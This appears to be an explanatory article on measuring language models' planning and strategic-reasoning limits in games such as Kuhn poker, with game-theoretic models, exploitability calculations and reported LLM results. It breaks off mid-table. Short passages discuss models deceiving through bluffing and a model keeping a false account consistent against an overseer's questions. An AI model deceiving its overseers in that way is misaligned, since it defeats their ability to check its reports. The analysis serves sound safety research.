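# Planning limits of language models in adversarial games with hidden information

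## What is a planning limit, and why look for it in games with hidden information?

A planning limit is the point on a stated scale beyond which a player's choices are no longer reliably good. The scale may count the moves a player considers in advance, the rounds of reasoning about what an opponent expects, or the turns of a long interaction. The players here are large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a given text. People now also use them to negotiate, compete and make decisions over many steps. The games, of which poker is the standard example, are adversarial, so one side gains at the other's expense. They also have hidden information, meaning at least one player lacks a relevant fact, such as the other's cards, role or payoffs.

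The idea that rational choice has limits long predates language models. Economic theory traditionally assumed a decision-maker who knew all the options and had unlimited skill in calculation. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed replacing this assumption with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. He named the proposal "bounded rationality" in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. The term covers decision-making that falls short of the optimum because information, computation or time is limited.

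Simon's own example was chess. There are about 10<sup>24</sup> legal ways to play sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each side. Simon searched only for clearly won positions and for replies that might spoil them, which cut the lines he had to examine in two test positions to fewer than 100. *The game of chess* (Simon and Schaeffer, 1992) later described good play as doing as well as possible with limited computing power, whether it is concentrated on a few variations or spread thinly over many.

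On this view, falling short of the optimum is not always a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to be perfectly rational, even if that cost more than the prize. Language models also work under budgets. Much of their reasoning is a chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer or action, and a model that blunders after writing fifty words may avoid the mistake after five thousand. A measured planning limit therefore applies only to a particular model with a particular reasoning budget and set of tools.

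### Kuhn poker

In chess, both players can see the whole position. To study what changes when some information is hidden, the mathematician Harold Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) reduced poker to a game small enough to solve by hand. Kuhn computed every optimal strategy and found that bluffing was still part of optimal play, although people generally regarded it as a matter of psychology that mathematics could not explain.

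Kuhn numbered his three cards 1, 2 and 3; later accounts such as *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) use a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts an ante of one chip into the pot and receives one card face down. The third card stays out of play. The first player may check, which means passing without a bet, or bet one chip. If both players check, the higher card wins the two antes. If the first player checks and the second bets, the first must either call, by matching the bet, or fold and give up the pot. If the first player bets, the second has the same choice. After a call, the higher card wins the pot of four chips.

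In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the queen knows that the opponent has either the jack or the king, but not which. An information set is the game theory term for a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, six for each player, and each contains two situations. Ganzfried (2021) explains in *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* that a player has to behave the same way in both situations, since nothing the player can see distinguishes them.

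What the player can have is a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden facts. Before any betting, the holder of the queen should give the jack and the king a probability of one half each. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, apply the word to language models in this sense, and note that it need not match what philosophers of mind mean by belief. (Their version of Kuhn poker has three players, twenty cards and up to three rounds of betting, so the solution below does not carry over to it.)

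Three more terms complete the vocabulary. A mixed strategy leaves some choices to chance, with fixed probabilities, whereas a pure strategy names one action for every information set. A best response is the strategy that earns most against a given strategy of the opponent. When each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, no player gains by changing strategy alone, and the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Kuhn poker has no equilibrium in pure strategies. The second player has exactly one equilibrium strategy:

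| Second player's card | After a check | Facing a bet |
|---|---|---|
| King | Bet | Call |
| Queen | Check | Call one time in three |
| Jack | Bet one time in three | Fold |

The first player has many optimal strategies. She can open with a bet on the king as often as she likes, as long as she adjusts how often she bets the jack and calls with the queen. If she always bets the king, she must bet the jack a third of the time and, after checking the queen, call a bet two-thirds of the time. If she never bets the king, she must never bet the jack and must call with the queen a third of the time. With any of these strategies, she loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand against sound play, which Kuhn attributed to the disadvantage of having to take the initiative.

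### Why a sound player sometimes bluffs

The one-in-three figure follows from the first player's odds when deciding whether to call. Suppose the first player holds the queen, checks, and sees a bet. The pot now holds three chips and a call costs one, so calling is profitable on average if the bettor has the jack more than one time in four. If the second player bets every king and a share *x* of jacks, the chance that a bet comes from a jack is *x*/(1 + *x*), which equals one quarter when *x* is one third.

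If the second player never bets with a jack, every bet he makes means a king. An observant first player then folds every queen, and his king earns nothing beyond the ante. If he bets every jack, she calls with every queen and his bluffs lose money. If he bets one jack in three, she earns the same with a queen whether she calls or folds, so she can't exploit how often he bluffs. He sometimes calls with the queen for a similar reason, since she could profitably bluff with every jack if he always folded the queen to a bet.

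When the first player bluffs at this rate, an opponent who knows the equilibrium and sees a bet estimates the chance of a jack at one quarter, which is exactly right over many hands. But in a hand where the bettor does hold the jack, the bet has lowered the opponent's estimate from one half to one quarter, moving it away from the truth to the bettor's benefit. The bluff therefore still counts as deception in the sense used here, which is behaviour that induces a false belief in another party and serves the deceiver's aim. Ganzfried also counts the reverse manoeuvre as deceptive, in which the first player checks a king to lure the opponent into betting.

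The correct bluffing rate depends on the stakes. Kuhn also solved the game for other ratios of bet to ante. When the bet is half the ante, the second player should bluff with one jack in five, and when it is at least twice the ante, he should never bluff. The correct rate also depends on the opponent. Against someone who folds every queen, the best response is to bet every jack, which is three times the equilibrium rate. The family of equilibria shows that the first player can stop bluffing entirely without reducing her expected winnings, as long as she also never opens with a bet when she holds the king. A low bluffing rate alone is therefore weak evidence about a model's ability. It is more informative for the second player in the standard game, where never bluffing reduces his expected winnings by an amount that can be computed exactly.

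### Why positions cannot be valued one at a time

A chess program can stop its search after some number of moves, estimate the value of each position it reached, and choose the move that leads to the best one. The value of a chess position does not depend on what the players would have done in other positions.

In Kuhn poker, the prospects of a bluff can depend on what the opponent would have done with a card she may not have. When the second player holds the jack and sees a check, the first player has either the queen or the king. If she always bets with the king, the check means she has the queen. If she always checks with both cards, they remain equally likely. The second player's card, the pot and the betting so far are the same in both cases, and so may be the way she responds to a bluff when she has the queen, but the bluff's prospects are quite different.

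Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, isolate the effect in a game they call Coin Toss. One player sees how a coin has landed and can sell it or play on. If she plays on, the other player guesses the side, and she wins a dollar if he is wrong and loses a dollar if he is right. When selling earns her 50 cents for heads and loses her 50 cents for tails, he should guess heads 25% of the time. If those two values are swapped, he should guess heads 75% of the time. His part of the game is the same in both cases, but the swap changes which side gives her more reason to play on, and he has to account for that even though he only guesses when she hasn't sold.

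Looking ahead and stopping early fails for a related reason. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. In equilibrium, each player plays rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays this mixture, all three choices have an expected value of zero. A player who looks one move ahead and fills in those zeros finds every option equally good and cannot recover the 40/40/20 split. The mistake is treating the opponent's reply as fixed, when a real opponent would notice too much rock and adapt. Their remedy is to let the opponent choose among several strategies where the search stops.

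According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), the value of a position in a game with hidden information generally depends on what is publicly visible and on a probability distribution over what each player may privately hold. A language model that judges each hand only by its card and the pot ignores that distribution, and calculating more carefully does not correct the omission.

### Four kinds of limit

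Hidden information therefore requires several abilities at once, and a player can reach the limit of any of them. One is lookahead depth, the number of future moves a player considers when choosing a move. It is always small in Kuhn poker, but a first player who checks with the queen without considering that the opponent may then bet has not looked far enough ahead.

Strategic depth is the number of rounds of "my opponent expects me to..." reasoning behind a choice, which game theorists call level *k*. A player who bets because her card is high uses none. A player who bets a jack because she expects her opponent to take it for a king uses one, and an opponent who calls because he expects that bluff uses two. Strategic depth differs from lookahead, which is the number of moves a player plans ahead. Rock-paper-scissors ends after one simultaneous move, but the players can keep guessing at each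 other's guesses indefinitely. A forced sequence in chess may last ten moves and require hardly any guessing about what the opponent is thinking.

Tracking hidden facts accurately means holding the right beliefs about them. If the first player checks with a queen and the opponent bets, the first player should lower the probability that the opponent has the jack from one half to one quarter. A player who stays at one half will call too often, even if all their later reasoning is correct.

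The remaining limit is on how well a player stays consistent over a long interaction. It shows in games where a player claims a false role and must keep each new answer compatible with all the earlier ones. The player may handle any single question well and still contradict their third answer in their fortieth. This limit hardly shows in Kuhn poker, where a hand lasts at most three actions.

These limits can occur separately. Sobotka and colleagues report that the internal states of several language models held more accurate estimates of hidden facts than the models gave when asked, that these estimates became less coherent over extended play, and that the models often chose actions inconsistent with the estimates. One or more of these faults could cause a poor final score. Hidden-information games help distinguish them because the experimenter knows the concealed card or role and can compare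 a model's belief with it, and in the small games also knows what optimal play looks like.

### Unable or unwilling

Suppose a language model plays the second seat in standard Kuhn poker for a thousand hands and never once bets the jack. One explanation is that it cannot work out why it should. Another is that its developers trained it to be honest, and the training has carried over to a card game in which bluffing is within the rules. The record of play looks the same either way. Only in the case of inability is the result evidence of a planning limit. (Unwillingness here means a disposition that training has left in the model's behaviour, and implies nothing about experience.)

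If a model is unable to bluff well, it should improve when given more time to reason, and a more capable successor should also do better. A model that is unwilling to bluff might calculate the correct bluffing frequency when asked for it as an arithmetic problem, but still not bluff during a game. It might also start bluffing after its instructions change, even if the new instructions contain no new information about poker.

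The distinction matters outside games. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a page of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda for its Alignment Project, observes that people may be able to rely on an AI system to supervise or design other models if they trust it to be honest or incapable of deceiving them. These two properties would fail under different conditions. A system that can't deceive people may become able to as it grows more capable, while an honest system may stop being honest if it faces new incentives or is trained further.

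### Why the question is asked

The same agenda lists bounded rationality as a separate research area because researchers want to predict how powerful AI systems will behave. AISI names three ways to estimate this. Researchers can extrapolate from the behaviour of current, less capable models. They can also calculate either the Nash equilibrium, which describes agents with unlimited computing power, or the best strategy for an agent with limited computing power. AISI asks whether other approaches, such as those from behavioural economics, would suggest meaningfully different behaviour.

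It is easy to construct cases where the three existing bases would disagree, though its agenda does not include that claim. Extrapolating from the model that never bluffs from the second seat leads to the prediction that its successors will not bluff either, but the equilibrium strategy is to bluff with one jack in three. The calculation for a limited agent gives the same answer as equilibrium, because Kuhn poker is small enough for any modern computer to solve. In larger games the two may differ. Brown and Sandholm put two-player limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes, at 10<sup>13</sup> decision points, and researchers have essentially solved it. The no-limit version has 10<sup>161</sup>, far too many to solve whole, so a player with limited computing power has to approximate, and the best feasible approximation may differ from the equilibrium in places. An approximation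 can still be very strong. The poker program Libratus beat top human professionals at no-limit hold'em in 2017 by computing a rough strategy for the whole game and refining parts of it during play.

Planning limits matter to AISI because they affect whether proposed methods for aligning and controlling AI systems will work. Those methods depend on what a system can compute as well as on what it would gain. The agenda suggests studying cases in which the human principal and the AI agent are both bounded, but the human much more so. In such cases, the model's limit is informative mainly when compared with the human's. For example, if a model can keep a false account consistent for at most twenty questions, that limit protects an overseer who can ask and check thirty, but not one who has time for only ten.

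## How can a planning limit be expressed as a number?

An experimenter can read a limit of twenty questions from a transcript. Depth of reasoning about an opponent is harder to measure, because only the resulting choices are visible. Behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games, approaches the problem with formal models of imperfect players. Each model has one or two adjustable numbers, which researchers fit to the observed choices. Exploitability instead measures how much a player could lose because of the flaws in a strategy, whatever caused them.

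### Levels of reasoning

The level-*k* model starts from a level-0 player, who doesn't think about the opponent at all and in most versions chooses at random. A level-1 player makes the best response to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best response to level 1, and so on. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, write the rule as

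*a*(*k*) = BR(*a*(*k* − 1)),

where *a*(*k*) is the action of a level-*k* player and BR stands for best response.

The usual illustration is the "beauty contest", in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random choices average 50, so a level-1 player picks 33, and a level-2 player, expecting others to pick 33, picks 22. In the Nash equilibrium everyone picks zero. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) reports that the average in experiments with people usually falls between 20 and 35.

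Level-*k* players hold an odd belief, since each of them expects every opponent to be exactly one level lower. A level-10 player in the beauty contest would pick a number below 1 and lose badly to a group averaging 30, where the winning number is 20. Camerer and colleagues' cognitive hierarchy model replaces the single assumed level with a distribution over all lower levels. If *f*(*h*) is the true share of players at level *h*, a level-*k* player believes that the share is

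*g*<sub>*k*</sub>(*h*) = *f*(*h*) / [*f*(0) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)] for *h* below *k*,

and zero for level *k* and above. The shares follow a Poisson distribution, *f*(*k*) = e<sup>−*τ*</sup>*τ*<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*!, so a single number *τ*, the average level, describes the whole population. With *τ* = 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40% of opponents at level 0 and 60% at level 1. That implies an average of 40, and the player picks 27 instead of 22. Camerer and colleagues found that an average of about 1.5 steps fits human data from many games.

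Neither *k* nor *τ* separates what a player can work out from what the player expects of others. Against a group of random players, the right answer is 33. Someone who picks it may be unable to take another step of reasoning, or may be able to but think that nobody else will.

Kuhn poker exposes another difficulty. Suppose that level 0 takes each available action half the time, and that players split evenly between equally good actions, as Camerer and colleagues assume. The table shows what the second player then does with a jack after the first player checks.

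| Second player's level | First player he expects | His play with the jack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None in particular | Bets half the time |
| 1 | Acts at random, so folds to half of all bets | Always bets |
| 2 | Bets every jack and queen, checks half her kings | Never bets, since a check means a king |
| 3 | Checks every card, then calls with queen and king | Never bets, since she will call |
| 4 | Bets every king, checks and then folds her queens | Always bets, since a check means a queen |

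The table doesn't include the correct rate of one bluff in three. A best response is a single action unless two are exactly tied, so these players always bluff or never bluff, and moving to a higher level doesn't bring them closer to equilibrium. A player who never bluffs could be at level 2 or level 3. Zhang and Sarkar state that a game can reveal a player's level up to some maximum only if every level up to that maximum leads to a different action. This condition fails in their example of a game where players divide a pool of items. A level-1 player claims whatever level 0 leaves, and a level-2 player claims whatever level 1 leaves, which is the same bundle that level 0 claimed.

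### Precision of choice

Real players, including language models sampled with some randomness, don't always choose the action they rate highest. The logit response rule allows for this by making better actions more likely without making them certain:

*P*(*a*) = exp(*λu*(*a*)) / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> exp(*λu*(*b*)).

Here *u*(*a*) is the expected payoff of action *a*, the sum runs over all available actions, and *λ* is the response precision. At *λ* = 0, the player chooses at random. If the only two actions have expected payoffs of 3 and 2, a player with *λ* = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a player with *λ* = 3 picks it 95% of the time.

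The value of *λ* is hard to interpret without the units of the payoffs. If payoffs of 3 and 2 dollars are restated as 300 and 200 cents, *λ* must be divided by 100 to describe the same behaviour. Comparisons between games therefore need care. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, compare estimates for language models with a human range of 1.0 to 2.5, but caution that the human figures come from different games and experimental conditions. They also treat every round as a separate decision, so if a model improves during a game, its early exploration is counted as error and lowers *λ*.

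The formula also assumes that larger mistakes are rarer than smaller ones, which fits a player with occasional lapses of attention much better than one who consistently misjudges a particular situation. For example, a Kuhn poker player who plays perfectly except for folding every king to a bet gives up three chips each time, the largest mistake possible in the game. No single *λ* describes both this error and the player's otherwise perfect play, so the best-fitting value is a compromise that matches neither.

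### Quantal response equilibrium

The logit rule uses an expected payoff for each action, and in a game that payoff depends on what the opponent does. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) addressed this in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* by introducing quantal response equilibrium, in which every player responds imprecisely and has correct beliefs about how likely the others are to choose each action. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe this as consistency between players' beliefs and the choices that result from them. Mathematically, the equilibrium is a fixed point where the logit formula holds for all players at once, each using the probabilities that the others' formulas produce.

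The difference matters for the bluff in Kuhn poker. Against an equilibrium first player, a second player with the jack loses one chip on average whether he bets or checks, so the logit rule on its own predicts that he bluffs half the time at every value of *λ*. But if he bluffed with half his jacks, a first player with the queen would earn more by calling than by folding. She would call more often, bluffing would become worse than checking, and he would bluff less. In a quantal response equilibrium these two adjustments balance, and as *λ* grows his bluffing rate approaches one in three. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that logit equilibria generally approach Nash equilibria as the noise disappears. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) extended the idea to games with successive moves by applying it at each decision point.

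Quantal response equilibrium also predicts some human behaviour that Nash equilibrium gets wrong. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If the prize for matching on heads goes up, the matching player's Nash equilibrium frequency of heads doesn't change, and only the opponent's does. But people in experiments choose heads more often when it pays more. *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) cites this as a pattern that quantal response equilibrium can explain.

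A cognitive hierarchy assumes that players choose the best response to mistaken beliefs about their opponents. Quantal response equilibrium assumes that players have correct beliefs but make errors in choosing a response. A language model could make both kinds of error, so neither assumption is obviously right for it.

Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok (2008) showed in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, without further assumptions about the random errors, the model can fit any pattern of choices in any game written as a table of payoffs. Fixing the logit form in advance is one such assumption, and it has to be defended separately because a good fit can't show that the errors have that form.

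### Fitting depth and precision together

Rogers and colleagues combined the two approaches in truncated quantal response equilibrium. A level-*k* player responds with precision

*λ*<sub>*k*</sub> = *γk*,

so players who reason more deeply also choose more precisely. "Truncated" refers to their beliefs, since in the version that links the two models players act as if nobody at their own level or above existed. Level 0 chooses at random. Level 1 responds to level 0 with precision *γ*, and level 2 responds with precision 2*γ* to a mixture of levels 0 and 1 in their true proportions. If *γ* grows without bound, everyone above level 0 makes best responses and the model turns into a cognitive hierarchy.

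Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, fitted this model to 22 language models, among them OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The predicted frequency of each action is an average over levels, weighted by a Poisson distribution with mean *τ*. If a model chose action *j* a total of *c*<sub>*j*</sub> times and the predicted probability is *p*<sub>*j*</sub>(*τ*, *γ*), the fit picks the pair of values that maximises

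Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *c*<sub>*j*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*j*</sub>(*τ*, *γ*).

Jia and colleagues treat *τ* as the model's depth of reasoning and *γ* as the effect of the game's context, and estimate both separately for each game.

The two parameters can be hard to tell apart because a change in one can offset a change in the other. In the earlier choice between payoffs of 3 and 2, where the payoffs don't depend on an opponent, an average depth of 1.5 with *γ* = 1 predicts that the better action is chosen 76% of the time. An average depth of 3 with *γ* of about 0.43 gives the same prediction, as does the plain logit rule with *λ* of about 1.16. Separating depth from precision requires games in which different levels favour different actions, and enough choices in each game.

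A low estimate of depth needs checking against the choices themselves. Rogers and colleagues ran 17 matrix games with students. In one game, 63% of the choices were the equilibrium action, and quantal response equilibrium predicted 64%. The best-fitting cognitive hierarchy had *τ* = 0, which means purely random play, although the students were clearly not choosing at random. In that game, repeated best responses that start from random play never reach the equilibrium action, so no positive *τ* fitted the choices better than zero. In another game, a version of matching pennies with duplicated actions, the cognitive hierarchy fitted the data better than quantal response equilibrium did.

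### Search to a fixed depth

Level-*k* models leave out lookahead. The standard model of limited lookahead is depth-limited search. When it is the player's own turn in position *s*, the value of searching *d* moves ahead is

*V*<sub>*d*</sub>(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> *V*<sub>*d*−1</sub>(*s* after *a*).

In a game like chess, the minimum replaces the maximum on the opponent's turn. The search stops at *V*<sub>0</sub>, a rough estimate for any position before the end of the game. In chess, this might be a count of the remaining pieces.

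Suppose that the first player in Kuhn poker holds the queen and looks only one move ahead, assuming that both players show their cards immediately after a check. She would beat a jack and lose to a king, so she values a check at zero. But the second player can still bet after her check. If he plays the equilibrium strategy, he bets every king and a third of his jacks, which makes her check worth −1/3 of a chip. She therefore overestimates the check by a third of a chip. Searching to the end of the hand would remove this error if she predicted his strategy correctly.

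The model fails to meet that last condition in games with hidden information. Brown and colleagues showed with rock-paper-scissors that a single fixed value for each position leaves out the opponent's ability to adapt, and that searching further doesn't always fix this. Even in chess, *d* is difficult to infer from moves alone. A player who estimates positions well may find the same move at depth 2 that a player with a crude estimate finds at depth 8. Measuring lookahead depth therefore requires an assumption about the player's estimate of the positions where the search stops.

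### Exploitability in Kuhn poker

Exploitability takes the strategy as given and asks how much an opponent who knew it could gain. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, a paper on programs that adapt to their opponents in a small poker game, define it as

*ε*(*σ*<sub>*i*</sub>) = *v*<sub>−*i*</sub>(BR(*σ*<sub>*i*</sub>), *σ*<sub>*i*</sub>) − *v*\*<sub>−*i*</sub>.

Here *σ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the strategy being evaluated and −*i* is the opponent. The first term is what the opponent earns with a best response, and *v*\*<sub>−*i*</sub> is what the opponent earns in equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

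Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker never bluffs with the jack but otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy. The first player's best result with each card, in chips per hand, is as follows.

| First player's card | Against equilibrium play | Against a player who never bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | −1/3 | 0 |
| King | 7/6 | 7/6 |
| Average | −1/18 | +1/18 |

With the jack, she can check and give up her ante, which loses one chip. If she bets instead, he always calls with a king and wins two chips from her. With a queen, he folds two times in three, which wins her one chip, and calls one time in three, which loses her two, so she breaks even on average. The average over the two cards is −1, the same as for checking. His bluffs with the jack don't affect this average because she holds the only jack.

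She gains when she holds the queen. Suppose she checks and folds to any bet against equilibrium play. If he has the king, he bets and takes her ante. If he has the jack, he checks two times in three and she wins one chip, but one time in three he bluffs and she folds the better hand. She averages +1/3 against a jack and −1 against a king, or −1/3 overall. Calling every bet instead gives the same average. If he never bluffs, he bets only with the king, so she never folds the better hand. She then wins one chip when he has the jack and loses one when he has the king, which raises her average from −1/3 to 0.

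With the king, she can bet. An opponent with the jack folds, and she wins one chip. An opponent with the queen calls a third of the time, so she wins 4/3 chips on average. The two cards are equally likely, so betting wins her an average of 7/6 chips. Checking and waiting for a bluff would earn her as much against equilibrium play, but only one chip against this opponent.

She receives each card a third of the time, so her average is (−1 − 1/3 + 7/6)/3 = −1/18 against equilibrium play and (−1 + 0 + 7/6)/3 = +1/18 against the player who never bluffs. The difference is 1/9, so by never bluffing he can lose about 111 chips in a thousand hands compared with equilibrium play, enough to turn the favourable seat into a losing one. If he instead bluffs with every jack, her best reply is to call with every queen and check her kings, which doubles his loss to 2/9 per hand.

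Published exploitability figures are not all calculated the same way. Suppose a program plays both seats, playing perfectly in the first and never bluffing in the second. Its exploitability is 0 in the first seat and 1/9 in the second. The sum over both seats, which researchers call NashConv, is 1/9, while the average per seat is 1/18. Caen and colleagues report the average.

Computing exploitability requires the player's probabilities at every information set. A language model doesn't come with a list of these, so the experimenter has to estimate them from repeated play. The experimenter can fairly quickly tell a player who never bluffs from an equilibrium player, who bluffs a third of the time, because the equilibrium player would check ten such jacks in a row only 1.7% of the time. Rarer situations and smaller differences take far more hands. The estimate also applies only to the prompt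 used, since different wording may change the strategy and its exploitability. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) defines a language model's mixed strategy as a function of its information, its prompt and the underlying model.

Exploitability usually overestimates actual losses, because few opponents know a strategy in advance. In *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005) tested how fast a program could learn to exploit a fixed second player in Kuhn poker. After excluding plainly bad moves, they needed only two numbers to describe that player: how often he bluffs with the jack and how often he calls with the queen. Even so, their faster method took about 200 hands against a typical opponent to come close to the maximum profit, and their slower method had not come close after 900.

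Exploitability also doesn't measure how well a player takes advantage of others' mistakes. A perfect equilibrium player has an exploitability of zero, the best possible score, even if it wins only a fraction of what it could against an opponent who folds too much.

### Why match results can hide a weakness

Counting a model's losses against a very strong program detects only some errors. It works for a mistake such as folding a king to a bet in Kuhn poker, which is wrong against any opponent. Game theorists call such a choice dominated, because another choice does at least as well in every case and better in some. But Hoehn and colleagues point out that if one player in this game uses an equilibrium strategy and neither makes dominated moves, the first player loses 1/18 per hand no matter what else the other player does. A player who never bluffs therefore does as well against an equilibrium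 opponent as a perfect player would, because the opponent calls just often enough to make a bluff with the jack worth as much as a check.

Rock-paper-scissors is a starker example. In the ordinary version of the game, the equilibrium strategy is to choose moves at random. Someone who always plays rock against an opponent using that strategy wins, draws and loses equally often, so their average loss is zero. If the opponent switches to paper, the rock player loses every round.

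The gap can also be large in bigger games. Caen and colleagues used Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, two betting rounds and 936 information sets, which is still small enough for exact calculation. One of their test opponents raised far too often and had an exploitability of 1.26 big blinds (a standard unit of stakes in poker) per hand. An equilibrium player won only about 0.02 big blinds per hand from it, an amount that could easily be luck. StratFormer, which adapted to its opponents, won 0.84 from it. The opponent lost so little to the equilibrium player because Caen and colleagues changed its behaviour only where the equilibrium strategy mixes several actions, and those actions are all equally good against an equilibrium player.

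### One behaviour, several causes

Trained honesty is only one possible reason why a language model in the second seat never bluffs with the jack. It may be reasoning shallowly, betting high cards and checking low ones without considering what a bet would suggest to the opponent. It may have misread the jack as a queen, in which case checking is correct given that belief. It may also expect the first player to call with every queen, in which case a bluff always loses and checking is the best response. The missing bluffs raise the model's exploitability by the same amount in all these cases, because exploitability depends only on what the player does.

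Bluffing rates alone can't identify a model's precision parameter *λ* either, because the model may also be averse to bluffing. Suppose that it calculates correctly but subtracts a penalty *c* from the value of every bluff, a simple way to represent trained honesty. Against an equilibrium opponent, bluffing and checking would otherwise have the same expected value, so the logit rule gives a bluffing rate of 1/(1 + exp(*λc*)). This rate depends only on the product *λc*, so a precise player with a mild aversion (*λ* = 3, *c* = 1) and an imprecise player with a strong one (*λ* = 1, *c* = 3) both bluff about 5% of the time.

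Leaving the aversion out of the formula can give a badly misleading result. Against a first player who checks every card and folds every queen to a bet, a bluff with the jack loses half a chip on average and a check loses a whole chip, so any positive *λ* predicts bluffing more than half the time. If a model never bluffs, the best-fitting value on this decision is *λ* = 0, the value for random choice, even though the model makes the same choice in every hand.

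More hands of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise. Other decisions can help tell some of the explanations apart. A player who mistakes the jack for a queen and otherwise follows the equilibrium strategy would also call a third of the bets it faces with the jack, which makes no sense for a player who knows its card. An honest player and a shallow one would both fold the jack, so their play with it can't distinguish them.

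## How deeply do models reason about an opponent who is reasoning about them?

A game can reveal how deeply a player reasons only if each level of reasoning leads to a different action. Simple division games don't meet this condition because a level-2 player makes the same claim as a level-0 player. Zhang and Sarkar call the condition level-*K* distinguishability, and in August 2026 they presented four games that meet it up to level 9 or 10.

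Ring 11–20, a new game, seats five players in a circle. Each picks a whole number from 1 to 20 and earns that many points. Picking exactly 3 less than the left neighbour earns 10 extra points, and picking exactly 7 more than the right neighbour earns 3 extra. A level-0 player ignores the others and picks 20. A level-1 player expects 20 from both neighbours and picks 17, for 27 points. A level-2 player picks 14 for 24 points, and a level-3 player picks 11 for 21.

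The pattern of subtracting 3 at each level breaks at level 4. When both neighbours pick 11, going 3 lower earns only 18 points, while picking 18 earns 21 because it is 7 more than 11. The sequence from level 0 to level 9 is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, and level 10 returns to 20. A model that only subtracts 3 each time would continue from 11 with 8, 5 and 2, which match no level.

The other three games are variants of well-known games. Their sequences change in equal steps, except for the last step in the Nash demand game, so a model could get most of the answers by extending a pattern.

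| Game | Rules | Choices from level 0 to level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | Ask for 50 to 70 and receive it, plus 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for exactly 1 less | 70, 68, 66, … 50 |
| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10 and pay the bid, win or lose; the higher bidder wins 12, and a tie gives each player 6 | 0, 1, 2, … 10 |
| Nash demand | Demand 1 to 20 and receive it if the two demands total at most 20; if they exceed 20, the lower demand earns 80% of its value and the higher earns nothing | 20, 19, … 11, 9 |

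In all four games, the players choose at the same time and no cards or roles are hidden, so each player only has to work out what the opponent will do. The results are therefore evidence only about strategic depth.

### When the model knows the opponent's level

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They switched reasoning on where the model supported it and requested a cap of 8,192 tokens (word fragments) per reply. The opponents ranged from level 0 to level 9, so correct play required a depth of 1 to 10. Each model faced every combination 20 times.

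When the prompt described the opponent's level, DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen answered correctly in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game, although Gemma was less accurate at depths 9 and 10. Sonnet answered correctly in only 41% to 54% of trials. Beyond depth 4, it consistently played one level below the correct answer, so it was still within one level in at least 91% of trials in every game.

To find out why, Zhang and Sarkar had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, copy out the sequence of choices in each chain of thought. Sonnet's individual best responses were correct, but its sequences were too short. In the modified 11–20 game, for example, a level-5 opponent asks for 60 and the right reply is 58. A player who stops one step early expects the opponent to ask for 62 and so asks for 60, even though each step is correct.

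Sonnet's shortfall doesn't seem to come from a limit on depth, because a player who could manage only four steps would stay at level 4 as the target rose to 10, whereas Sonnet kept climbing and stayed one level behind. The shortfall also began exactly where the prompts changed. They described opponents up to level 3 in words, such as a player who assumes that others are basic strategists, and identified higher levels by number. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the depth. Sonnet may have taken the number in the prompt as its own level. If it read "Level 5" and played as a level-5 player, it would ask for 60. Describing every level in both ways would test this.

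### When the model has to infer the level

In the other condition, the prompt didn't mention levels, but the model could request a list of 30 choices the opponent had made in earlier games. Zhang and Sarkar generated these choices with the logit rule, so λ here is the simulated opponent's precision, not the model's. At λ = 1 and λ = 3, the choices were noisy and accuracy fell. At λ = 10, the choices clustered more clearly around one number, but the results still varied greatly between games.

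| Game | Correct when told the level | Correct when inferring it (λ = 10) | Depths at which the "correct" answer also earns most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% | 8 of 10 |
| Ring 11–20 | 41–87% | 55–66% | 4 of 9 |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% | 1 of 10 |
| Nash demand | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% | 0 of 10 |

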